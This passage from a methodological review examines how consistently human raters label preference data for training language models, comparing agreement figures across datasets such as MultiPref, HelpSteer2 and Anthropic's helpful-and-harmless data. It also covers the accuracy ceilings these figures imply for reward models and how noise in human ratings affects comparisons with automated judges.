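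Assigning types is also a matter of judgement. The coding guide describes a typical non-attitude as a score for generic or factual content about which a stable preference seems implausible. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that the types are meaningful, but the result partly follows from how they defined the types. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

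The 44 pairs are also a poor sample of the judgements that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. Exact repeats tend to be short and formulaic, and only four pairs involved ethical or political values.

Some of the pairs may come from a single occasion. After the opening prompt, PRISM participants scored two answers from the same model at each turn. The two answers to a message like "Thank you" could be identical, so a person may have seen both copies at once. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is surprising on a slider with hidden numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have scored one copy and left the slider for the other untouched.

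### Different wordings in PluriHarms

PluriHarms raters never scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording changed the raters' scores. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Average scores for the two wordings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
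| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

The reactor result is weaker evidence of unstable judgement than it looks. One researcher judged the two prompts equivalent, but raters scored one 15 points higher on average, so many may have seen a real difference between them. The app prompts are better evidence. Their average scores are nearly equal, so the large individual differences must run in both directions and cancel out. But they are only one pair of prompts, on a technical subject that many raters may not understand.

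In the other four pairs, the researcher expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 31 of 392 comparisons (8%), a rater scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the milder one. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but accept that some raters may have unusual values.

The four pairs also inflate the 36% inconsistency rate. In about 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected. This count uses the appendix's definition of a consistent response. The main text's definition is different and doesn't fit the published averages.

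### Does filtering change the verdict?

The two results with the clearest practical consequences compare more and less consistent raters in PluriHarms, without using repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's scores on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's scores drawn at random. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

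The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive.

But prompts on one theme can differ in severity. Suppose a theme has five increasingly harmful prompts. A strict rater scores all five 100, and a lenient rater scores them 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. Both might give the same scores a month later, yet the strict rater's scores have no variance within the theme and the lenient rater's have a lot. A lenient person with stable views can therefore look inconsistent, which could produce the reported pattern even if nobody contradicted themselves.

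Ghafouri and colleagues tested how filtering out less consistent raters affects majority verdicts. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix does not show how they calculated this percentage. It lists 17 flipped prompts with panels from the more consistent half of raters and 11 with panels from the less consistent half. The percentage would match 17 flips out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 out of about 150. If the second is right, the percentage includes flips that occurred after removing the more consistent raters.

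Either way, the comparison needs a baseline of panels drawn from random halves of the raters, because verdicts on borderline prompts can flip whenever the panel changes. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not retrain a reward model and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, and raters did not fall into separate good and bad groups. Bakker and colleagues did find two clusters, but they used a different measure. Random clicking is much easier to detect when people rate the same statement twice.

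### Collecting useful repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They also suggest putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of labeling.

Twenty repeated items are enough to detect raters who choose at random, but not to reliably distinguish a rater whose long-run self-agreement is 80% from one at 85%. With A-or-B labels, a rater who chooses at random will match at least 14 of 20 earlier labels about 6% of the time, while a rater with 80% self-agreement will do so about 91% of the time.

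Developers should swap the positions of the two responses when they repeat a comparison. A rater who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict every earlier label if it is reversed. Developers should also repeat some items with several raters. If most of them change their answers, the cause is more likely to be the item or the question than carelessness.

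### Changes in a rater's state

Having raters label the same item again soon after the first time can miss influences that last for hours or weeks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may shift what raters prefer, and suggest that people under sustained strain may come to favor responses that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay practical advice. A rater in that state could give the same label twice in one afternoon and a different one after a week off.

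Random changes of mood would mostly average out over many labels, but a shift in one direction would not. If a fraction *f* of labels come from raters in a state that raises their probability of choosing response A by δ, the overall probability rises by *f*δ. With *f* at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53% for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score then rises by about 0.12 relative to B's. Training a language model to maximize those scores could make the style those raters favored more common.

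Shared working conditions could also make the ratings less informative. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their ratings provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but doesn't change its size.

The arithmetic follows from the assumptions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that people who compare model responses experience similar strain, or that such strain changes their preferences, so the entire link from working conditions to model behavior is a hypothesis.

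Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records of who rated what and when. Their other predictions concern the models' outputs. For example, the validating style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest when they ask neutral factual questions.

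The proposed audit uses 200 prompts in four categories and measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model. The pilot would test whether the measurements work, but it could not show that raters' states caused any difference between the stages, because they also differ in training data and methods.

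A developer with access to raters could test the idea more directly by having them repeat the same comparisons at the start and end of shifts, and before and after work on distressing material. The order of the two conditions should vary between raters so that the effect of practice is not mistaken for an effect of strain.

### When a consistent rater means something else

Repeated ratings can't show whether a rater understands the question differently from everyone else. Ana and Chloe, who disagreed about the advice on losing a job, would both pass a consistency filter if Ana always took "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and Chloe always took it to mean informative. Someone who wavers between the two meanings might fail the filter, despite being the only one of the three to notice that the question is ambiguous.

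Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements. With enough data, developers can also look for differential item functioning, in which people who answer alike on most related items differ systematically on one of them. If the interviews show that "helpful" has several meanings, asking for separate ratings of accuracy, practical use and emotional support would let Ana and Chloe each record what they think.

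## Agreement in published preference datasets and why raters differ

Developers who report agreement on preference labels mostly give figures between 60% and 80%. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time, so the raters share some standards, but they usually disagree on 20% to 40% of comparisons. We can't tell from these percentages whether the raters made mistakes, read the prompt differently or wanted different things, so we need to look at the comparisons they disagreed on.

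### What developers have reported

The earliest figures in the table come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, for which OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Anthropic described its helpful-and-harmless data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers chatted with a model and at every turn picked the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model.

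The figures for two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), for which students relabeled 720 of Anthropic's comparisons.

| Data | Year of figure | Pairs of people | Measure | Result | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
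| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Two raters | Raw agreement | 72% | Left out |
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Rater and researcher | Raw agreement | 77% ± 2% | Left out |
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Two researchers | Raw agreement | 73% ± 4% | Left out |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Two screened raters | Raw agreement | 72.6% ± 1.5% | Allowed in rankings, dropped for training |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Two unscreened raters | Raw agreement | 77.3% ± 1.3% | Allowed in rankings |
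| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | Crowd worker and researcher | Raw agreement | About 63% | Left out, with the weakest preferences |
| MultiPref | 2025 | Two crowd workers | Kappa, squared penalties | 0.27 | Allowed |
| HelpSteer2 | 2025 | Two crowd workers | Kappa, squared penalties | 0.39 | Equal scores count as ties |
| Anthropic data, relabelled | 2025 | Two students | Raw agreement | 59% | Count as a third answer |

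OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also be because OpenAI kept raters who agreed with the researchers during training and dismissed the lowest performers.

InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with one another more than the screened ones did. The screening tested how well candidates agreed with researchers and whether they could spot sensitive content, so it did not directly select people who would agree with one another. The unscreened group may also have ranked easier responses.

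### Why the figures can't be ranked

Agreement depends heavily on how similar the two responses are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a basic model and the other from a person, but about 65% of the time when both came from the same trained model. Almost no two percentages in the table differ by as much. Figures from 2020 and 2022 are therefore a poor guide to how often people would agree about two responses from a current model, since both may be good.

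Raw agreement also depends on how many options raters have. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) compares the 73% agreement between OpenAI's researchers with 60% in an earlier summarization study by Ziegler and colleagues. But raters in the earlier study chose the best of four responses, so random choices would match 25% of the time, compared with 50% when choosing between two. If the 60% refers to best-of-four choices, agreement beyond chance was about 0.47 in the earlier study and 0.46 in the later one.

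The way ties are counted can change an agreement figure by more than twenty percentage points. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's pairwise task, students could answer that they had no preference, and did so 20% of the time. The two students who judged each item gave the same answer on 59% of items and chose opposite responses on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one of them had a preference. The study's "strict" agreement is 59%, and its "soft" agreement, which also counts that 22%, is 81%.

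OpenAI's rule for the summaries, which leaves out every item on which either rater had no preference, gives a third result. The published shares imply that both students had no preference on about 9% of items, so they chose the same response on about 50%. Agreement under this rule is therefore 50/(50 + 19), or 72%. This happens to equal the figure for OpenAI's raters, although the students' strict agreement looks much worse.

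Leaving out ties also hides indifference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out when measuring consensus on each comparison, because it treats a tie as uncertainty rather than opposition. One vote for A and four ties then count as perfect consensus, as they would under Group Internal Agreement.

Anthropic's 63% agreement is low even though the company had already removed the comparisons on which crowd workers expressed the weakest preferences. The figure may understate agreement in the full dataset, because it comes from about 320 comparisons that Anthropic suspected were a poor sample. Its reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

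If both answers are equally common, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, almost the same as MultiPref's 0.27. But MultiPref's coefficient also depends on ties and the strength of each preference, so the similarity doesn't show that the two groups of raters were equally reliable.

### Responses that give people something to disagree about

Raters can also agree because the responses they compare don't differ in the ways that would have divided them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers two secular replies, both groups may choose the better written one, and the dataset will record agreement.

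The study tested whether this happens with everyday prompts. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between responses that reflected different values, and people within each country differed widely. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and the models' English answers matched the value preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values.

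They raised this share to 60% by asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, which is enough to show how opinion is divided, even where three or four raters could easily miss the division.

We should expect raters to agree less when the candidate responses differ on values, even if they rate just as carefully. A developer who wants one clear winner per prompt may see low agreement as a defect, but for a developer who wants to learn how users differ, high agreement could mean that the candidates were too alike.

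### Which datasets include individual labels

Many preference datasets have too little overlap between raters for anyone to recalculate agreement. OpenAI usually collected one label per summary comparison and measured agreement on a shared pool that supplied 10–20% of each rater's questions. In Anthropic's data, crowd workers judged replies in their own conversations, so researchers had to relabel a sample to measure agreement.

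MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters per comparison, but their creators originally published only combined labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels with the creators' support. Community Alignment is also suitable for studying disagreement because its raters overlap across prompts, and 44% of its annotations include a written explanation of the choice.

The original public version of HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 comparisons, also leaves out comparisons on which raters disagreed strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored them, bringing the total to about 12,000. Such filtering can greatly raise agreement without making the raters more reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairwise comparisons with the largest disagreements, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

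### How often raters take opposite sides

In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response on its own, from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant.

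"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair of responses as diverging if at least one rater prefers each response, unless every rating is a tie or a slight preference. This happens in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. At least one rater significantly prefers each response in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of disagreements overall but a larger share of strong ones.

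A pair counts as diverging even when the vote is uneven, such as three to one. The share of diverging pairs rises with the number of raters, as does Bakker and colleagues' share of divisive questions. If 70% of people prefer A on every item, the share of diverging pairs is 63% with three raters and 83% with five.

These shares also don't show whether raters disagree because their tastes differ. Four raters with identical preferences would still be divided on 40% of pairs if each made a mistake 12% of the time. The study's argument that raters have different preferences therefore depends on reading the disputed pairs.

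### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset and grouped the causes into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
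| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to describe ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
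| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help plan a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways to challenge a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mistaken answer to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa, which counted two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. These values show that the categories have some shared meaning, but only the MultiPref alpha exceeds Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. With samples this small, a share such as 38% could easily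 be off by ten percentage points.

The study concludes that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts, and that most reflect personal preferences rather than mistakes. Its examples make this plausible, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a question about a necklace needs a 356-word answer.

The percentages are weaker evidence of causes. The researchers inferred each cause from the responses and did not ask the raters to explain their choices. They also applied the list only to disputed pairs. Many pairs that raters agree about probably differ in length and format too, so we can't attribute disputes to these differences without knowing how common they are in undisputed pairs. For example, if 38% of undisputed pairs also differed noticeably in length, length would not help explain which pairs divide raters.

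The mix of prompts also affects the results. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why its raters disagree about refusals much more often than HelpSteer2's do. These shares may not hold for a dataset with different prompts.

### Reward models and automated judges on disputed pairs

A reward model that detected disagreement among raters would give the two responses in a disputed pair similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. They also had an automated judge compare the responses and recorded how often it chose a winner instead of a tie. The first column of results shows the average gap between the two responses' scores, using a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores.

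| Raters' answers | Reward model's score gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge declares a winner, HelpSteer2 | Judge declares a winner, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a preference | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Mostly call a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Diverge | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Diverge strongly | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

The study describes the reward models' scores for diverging pairs as similar to their scores for pairs that raters agree on. In this column, the score gap for all diverging pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and ties. The problem is clearer for strongly disputed pairs, whose gap is closer to the one for agreed preferences.

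The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. When a strongly disputed pair of responses was compared with an undisputed one, the new models rated the disputed pair as more divisive 58% to 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models trained on the same data did so 44% to 49% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The best new design was about as accurate as the ordinary models at predicting which response people prefer. The improvement is useful, but a detector at 65% would still mislabel many pairs.

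The judge picked a winner about as often on strongly disputed pairs as on agreed ones. If three of four raters prefer A, the judge can defensibly pick A, but these percentages don't show how often it chose the majority's preference.

The judge's treatment of refusals is more worrying. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A refusal that plainly stated that the model couldn't comply lost to other refusals 71% of the time. A developer who chose a cautious or terse policy would therefore get worse scores on questions that people disagree about.

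The researchers found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark based on real user prompts. They used one of their models to select 50 prompts likely to divide people. In all 21 cases where the dispute was over whether to comply, the benchmark's judge preferred the response that complied. Responses that asked the user for clarification lost in five of six cases, but six cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

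### Single ratings and pairwise choices

Developers often assume that people find it easier to compare two responses than to score each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having 33 graduate students do both tasks on the same material, at different times and in a different order. The students scored single responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers used those scores to work out which response each student preferred.

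| Measure | From single ratings | From pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 54% | 59% |
| Soft agreement | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Pairwise choices had higher strict agreement but lower soft agreement, and the kappas were almost equal. The study therefore found no evidence that comparisons produce more reliable labels. It used only two students per item, all from one group of computer science students, so it can't rule out a modest advantage.

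The format did change individual answers. A student's pairwise choice exactly matched the preference implied by their own ratings on only 60% of items, while two students making pairwise choices matched on 59%. The corresponding kappas were further apart, at 0.50 and 0.40. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from answers that the same person would have changed in another format or on another day.

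Dsouza and Kovatchev also found an overlap of only about 25% between the items with the largest disagreements in one format and those with the largest disagreements in the other. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item. But for single ratings they measured disagreement about each response's score, not about which response was better, so differences in strictness among raters could explain part of the low overlap.

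### Guidelines and expertise

Anthropic largely let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a larger and more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. OpenAI trained its raters, answered their questions and told them which qualities of a summary to weigh most. Detailed guidelines may help explain OpenAI's higher agreement, but the companies also used different tasks, raters and rules for ties, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the guidelines.

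Guidelines can also change the label that a careful rater should give. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one response is useful but contains a false claim, and the other is accurate but less useful. Raters who followed the instructions could all prefer the first response during training and the second during evaluation, which would give 100% agreement both times but opposite labels.

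In the work on summaries, pairs of researchers agreed 73% of the time and pairs of raters 72%, so expertise did not remove disagreement. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have revealed overlooked details, but it may also have led some researchers to defer to others, so the higher figure doesn't measure how well independent judgements match.

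Taking the most common label from three raters also increased agreement with researchers, from 72% to 77%. If each rater and researcher independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, we would expect a similar increase, to 78%. But independent differences in taste could produce the same pattern as independent mistakes.

Experts are most useful where the right answer takes effort to find. Anthropic told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts thoroughly. The workers often preferred responses with links that did not work.

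### What better instructions can change

Instructions help most when a rater has missed something. A developer can ask raters to open links, run code or check calculations, and give them enough time to do it. Raters who still can't judge the answer need different training or a way to pass the item to someone else.

When raters disagree over an unclear prompt, they often need more information instead of more rules. Two raters may prefer different explanations of Schrödinger's cat because one imagines a curious beginner asking and the other a physics student. If the developer tells them who is asking, both can judge the responses for the same reader. When nobody knows what the user meant, the developer can specify in the instructions whether to prefer a response that asks for clarification or one that covers several meanings. InstructGPT's raters could skip very unclear prompts, which also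 avoids the disagreement but leaves the model with no example of how to handle them.

A written policy can tell raters which requests a model should refuse. Their labels then record whether a response follows the policy rather than whether they wanted the model to comply. Raters will still disagree on some borderline requests, and a few worked examples may reduce that disagreement further.

A rule can also increase agreement on length and format, for example if raters must choose the shorter response when both are complete. Such a rule is reasonable if the developer has decided to build a concise assistant. But it does not change how much detail users want, so the higher agreement would not be evidence that people prefer short answers.

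Instructions reduce disagreement least when it comes from differences in taste. Raters can check whether both bean recipes imitate "Jabberwocky" and include all the ingredients. If both do, a rater who finds the first one funnier has no reason to give the same label as a rater who prefers the second.

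## What a level of agreement implies for reward models and automated judges

When two careful raters prefer different bean recipes, a reward model can match only one of them, because it gives each response a single score. Disagreement among raters therefore limits the accuracy any such model can reach when developers test it on individual labels.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose an item has two possible answers and a share *q* of all potential raters, at least one half, favours the majority's answer. Two random raters agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², the chance that both give the majority's answer plus the chance that both give the other one. A predictor that doesn't know whose label it has to match does best by always giving the majority's answer, which matches a random rater with probability *q*. If 90% of people prefer A, two raters agree 82% of the time and the best predictor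 matches a rater 90% of the time.

The accuracy ceiling is the average of *q* over all items. To relate it to the average agreement, *a*, write *d* for the majority's lead, 2*q* − 1, which is the Group Internal Agreement of the whole population. Agreement on an item is then (1 + *d*²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2. So raw agreement tells us the average of *d*², which is 2*a* − 1, but the ceiling depends on the average of *d*. Because *d* lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of its square and at most the square root of that average. This gives

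$$a \;\le\; \text{accuracy ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

| Raw agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

At 73% agreement, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is 73% if raters are unanimous on 46% of items and evenly split on the rest. It is about 84% if every item has an error rate of 16%. If *q*, the probability that a rater picks the majority label, is 95% on half of the items and 67% on the other half, the ceiling is about 81%. A reward model with an accuracy of 73% might therefore have no room to improve, or room to gain about 11 percentage points.

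A third rater per item doesn't narrow this range. With two possible answers, all three raters agree on (3*a* − 1)/2 of items, whatever the mix of easy and contested items. A fourth rater helps only slightly. At 73% agreement, four raters are unanimous on about 50% of items if the error rate is uniform, and on 53% if items are either unanimous or evenly split. Twenty raters would separate the two cases easily, since typical votes would be 17–3 with a uniform error rate and either 20–0 or close to 10–10 with the split items.

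A model can match raters more often than they match one another without being better than they are. Suppose 84% of raters always prefer the concise response, 16% always prefer the detailed one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two random raters agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the concise response matches a random rater 84% of the time. If the disagreement comes from independent mistakes instead, a model that matches a random rater 84% of the time makes fewer mistakes than one person, but no fewer than a majority vote of many raters. Neither agreement rate reveals mistakes that all the raters share, such as accepting the wrong date for a treaty.

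The formula assumes that raters judge independently and can't answer "tie", and that the test labels come from the same population as the labels used to measure agreement. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between crowd workers and researchers, so the formula doesn't apply to it. The crowd workers could be unanimous and still match the researchers only 63% of the time, and a model could then match every crowd label. Allowing ties raises the upper limit. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had three possible answers and agreed on 59% of items, so the limit could be as high as 75%, compared with 71% for two answers.

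A predictor can exceed the ceiling if its input indicates whose label it has to match. Hirota and colleagues tested this with the product ideas on which experts barely agreed. They gave language models up to nine past scores, either from the expert the model had to imitate or from other experts. The models usually came closer to the expert when given that expert's own scores. With GPT-5 mini, for example, alpha between the model's and the expert's scores for market size was 0.26 with the expert's own past scores and 0.05 with other experts'.

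Copying how strict an expert is would explain part of that gain. But in tests with other models, the personalised version also overlapped more with the expert's above-median ideas on five of the six criteria (all but innovativeness), a comparison that largely removes differences in strictness. The study may overstate the benefit of personalisation, because the alternative version was given no scores from the target expert, whereas pooled training data would normally include some.

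### Random and patterned disagreement in training data

Low agreement between raters limits a reward model's measured accuracy, but the model can still learn which response is better. If 90% of people prefer A and raters accidentally reverse 15% of their labels, 78% of the labels still favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 2.20 points to 1.27, but A still ranks higher.

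If raters disagree only because they sometimes reverse their choices at random, the main effect is that a developer needs more labels. The developer needs roughly 1/(2*a* − 1) times as many as with perfect raters, where *a* is the agreement rate. That is about twice as many at 73% agreement and five times as many at 60%.

Reidsma and Carletta showed in their simulation that random disagreement does limited harm, while a learner picks up patterned disagreement as if it were signal. They varied the strength of the real relationship in eight steps and created 200 versions of the labels, with kappas from 0 to 1. The results barely changed when they used alpha instead of kappa or changed the size of the dataset.

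The same argument applies to preference labels. Suppose that in two datasets, response length is unrelated to quality, and four in five raters choose the better response, or choose at random when the responses are equally good. The remaining raters always choose at random in one dataset and always choose the longer response in the other.

| | One in five chooses at random | One in five chooses the longer response |
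|---|---|---|
| Agreement when one response is better | 82% | 84% |
| Share choosing the longer response when quality is equal | 50% | 60% |
| Longer response's lead in score when quality is equal | 0 | 0.41 |

The second dataset has higher agreement, but a reward model trained on it learns to favour length. With more labels from the same people, the model would learn this preference more precisely. Testing on their labels would not reveal the problem either, because a model that favours length would predict their choices better. No cut-off for agreement can therefore guarantee that data is safe to train on.

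Random errors can also do harm. If raters make more of them on medical questions than on questions of style, the score differences for medical answers shrink more, so training a language model on those scores rewards improvements in its medical answers relatively less. A large reward model may also memorise wrong labels when data are scarce. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation used a single feature with five values, so it couldn't test for that.

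Later work adds two qualifications. Hirota and colleagues' results show that a pattern in disagreement can reflect a person's own standards, in which case removing it would discard information. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that comparing an automated judge with human raters can't expose errors that both make. Neither study trained reward models on the two kinds of disagreement, so the size of the effect in preference data remains uncertain.

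Reidsma and Carletta advise analysts to simulate the kind and amount of disagreement they suspect and measure its effect on the model. For preference labels, a developer could add a known length bias to some labels, retrain the reward model and see how much its scores change. This is more informative than checking whether alpha exceeds 0.8, although it covers only the biases the developer thinks of.

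### How unreliable ratings weaken correlations

Noise in human ratings also makes an automated judge look worse than it is. If each rating is a true score plus an independent error, the errors add to the variance of the ratings but not to their covariance with other scores. The observed correlation between two sets of scores therefore equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Spearman's correction for attenuation, which the normalised κₓ also uses, divides the observed correlation by that square root.

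This weakening explains why Krippendorff wanted high reliability for correlations. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.3 and both have a reliability of 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.24, which would be statistically significant with 100 items. If both have a reliability of 0.5, it drops to 0.15, which would not be significant.

The same effect makes judges hard to compare across studies. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with people's true average opinion. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the judge's scores will have a correlation of about 0.44 with that person's ratings and about 0.61 with the average of five people's ratings. The same judge would therefore appear better in a study that averages ratings from more people.

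Correcting the judge's correlation with human ratings for the raters' unreliability is valid if the errors are independent and the reliability describes the scores that entered the correlation. For a correlation with a five-person average, the correction should use the reliability of that average, not of one rater. If the judge and the raters share a bias toward long responses, their correlation is already too high, and the correction may raise it further. Low reliability also makes the corrected correlation unstable, as it does for the normalised κₓ.

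Whether to correct an agreement figure for the judge's own noise depends on what the figure is for. If a developer will use one judge's scores, those scores will include its noise, so the correction should cover only the human ratings. Correcting for both is reasonable when the question is whether people and models apply similar standards. If raters differ in taste, the corrected figure measures how well the judge tracks average opinion, and the judge may still disagree with many individuals.

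Li and colleagues provide the figures for such a correction in their study of students and language models. The table shows intraclass correlations between the two panels' average scores on the 0-to-5 scale, with 25 items per benchmark. The corrected column shows each value divided by the square root of the student panel's reliability. The correction is only approximate, because differences in strictness also lower an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

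| Task | Agreement between people and models | Corrected for noise in people's scores | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.92 | 10% |
| Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.91 | 10% |
| Toxicity | 0.86 | 0.88 | 13% |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Truthfulness | 0.57 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 9% |

The correction changes little because scores averaged over twelve people are already reliable. Noise in the human scores therefore can't explain why models do worse on summaries, truthfulness and open-ended answers. Noise in the models' scores is part of the explanation. When one model scored the same open-ended answers on three different scales, its scores had an average intraclass correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.96 for moral choices.

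Open-ended answers have the lowest agreement in the table and the smallest average gap. This can happen when most answers deserve similar scores, because a judge can then be close to the human score every time and still fail to pick out the better answers. The small gap is reassuring for a developer who wants a model's average score, but the low intraclass correlation matters more for one who wants to choose between responses.

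Li and colleagues found that the choice of scale affects agreement between people and models. Across all tasks, agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale. With 150 items, the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On open-ended answers, the 0-to-10 scale had the highest agreement. The study gives developers a good reason to keep the scale fixed when they compare judges, but only weak evidence that 0 to 5 is the best choice.

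### Judges compared with people on recent benchmarks

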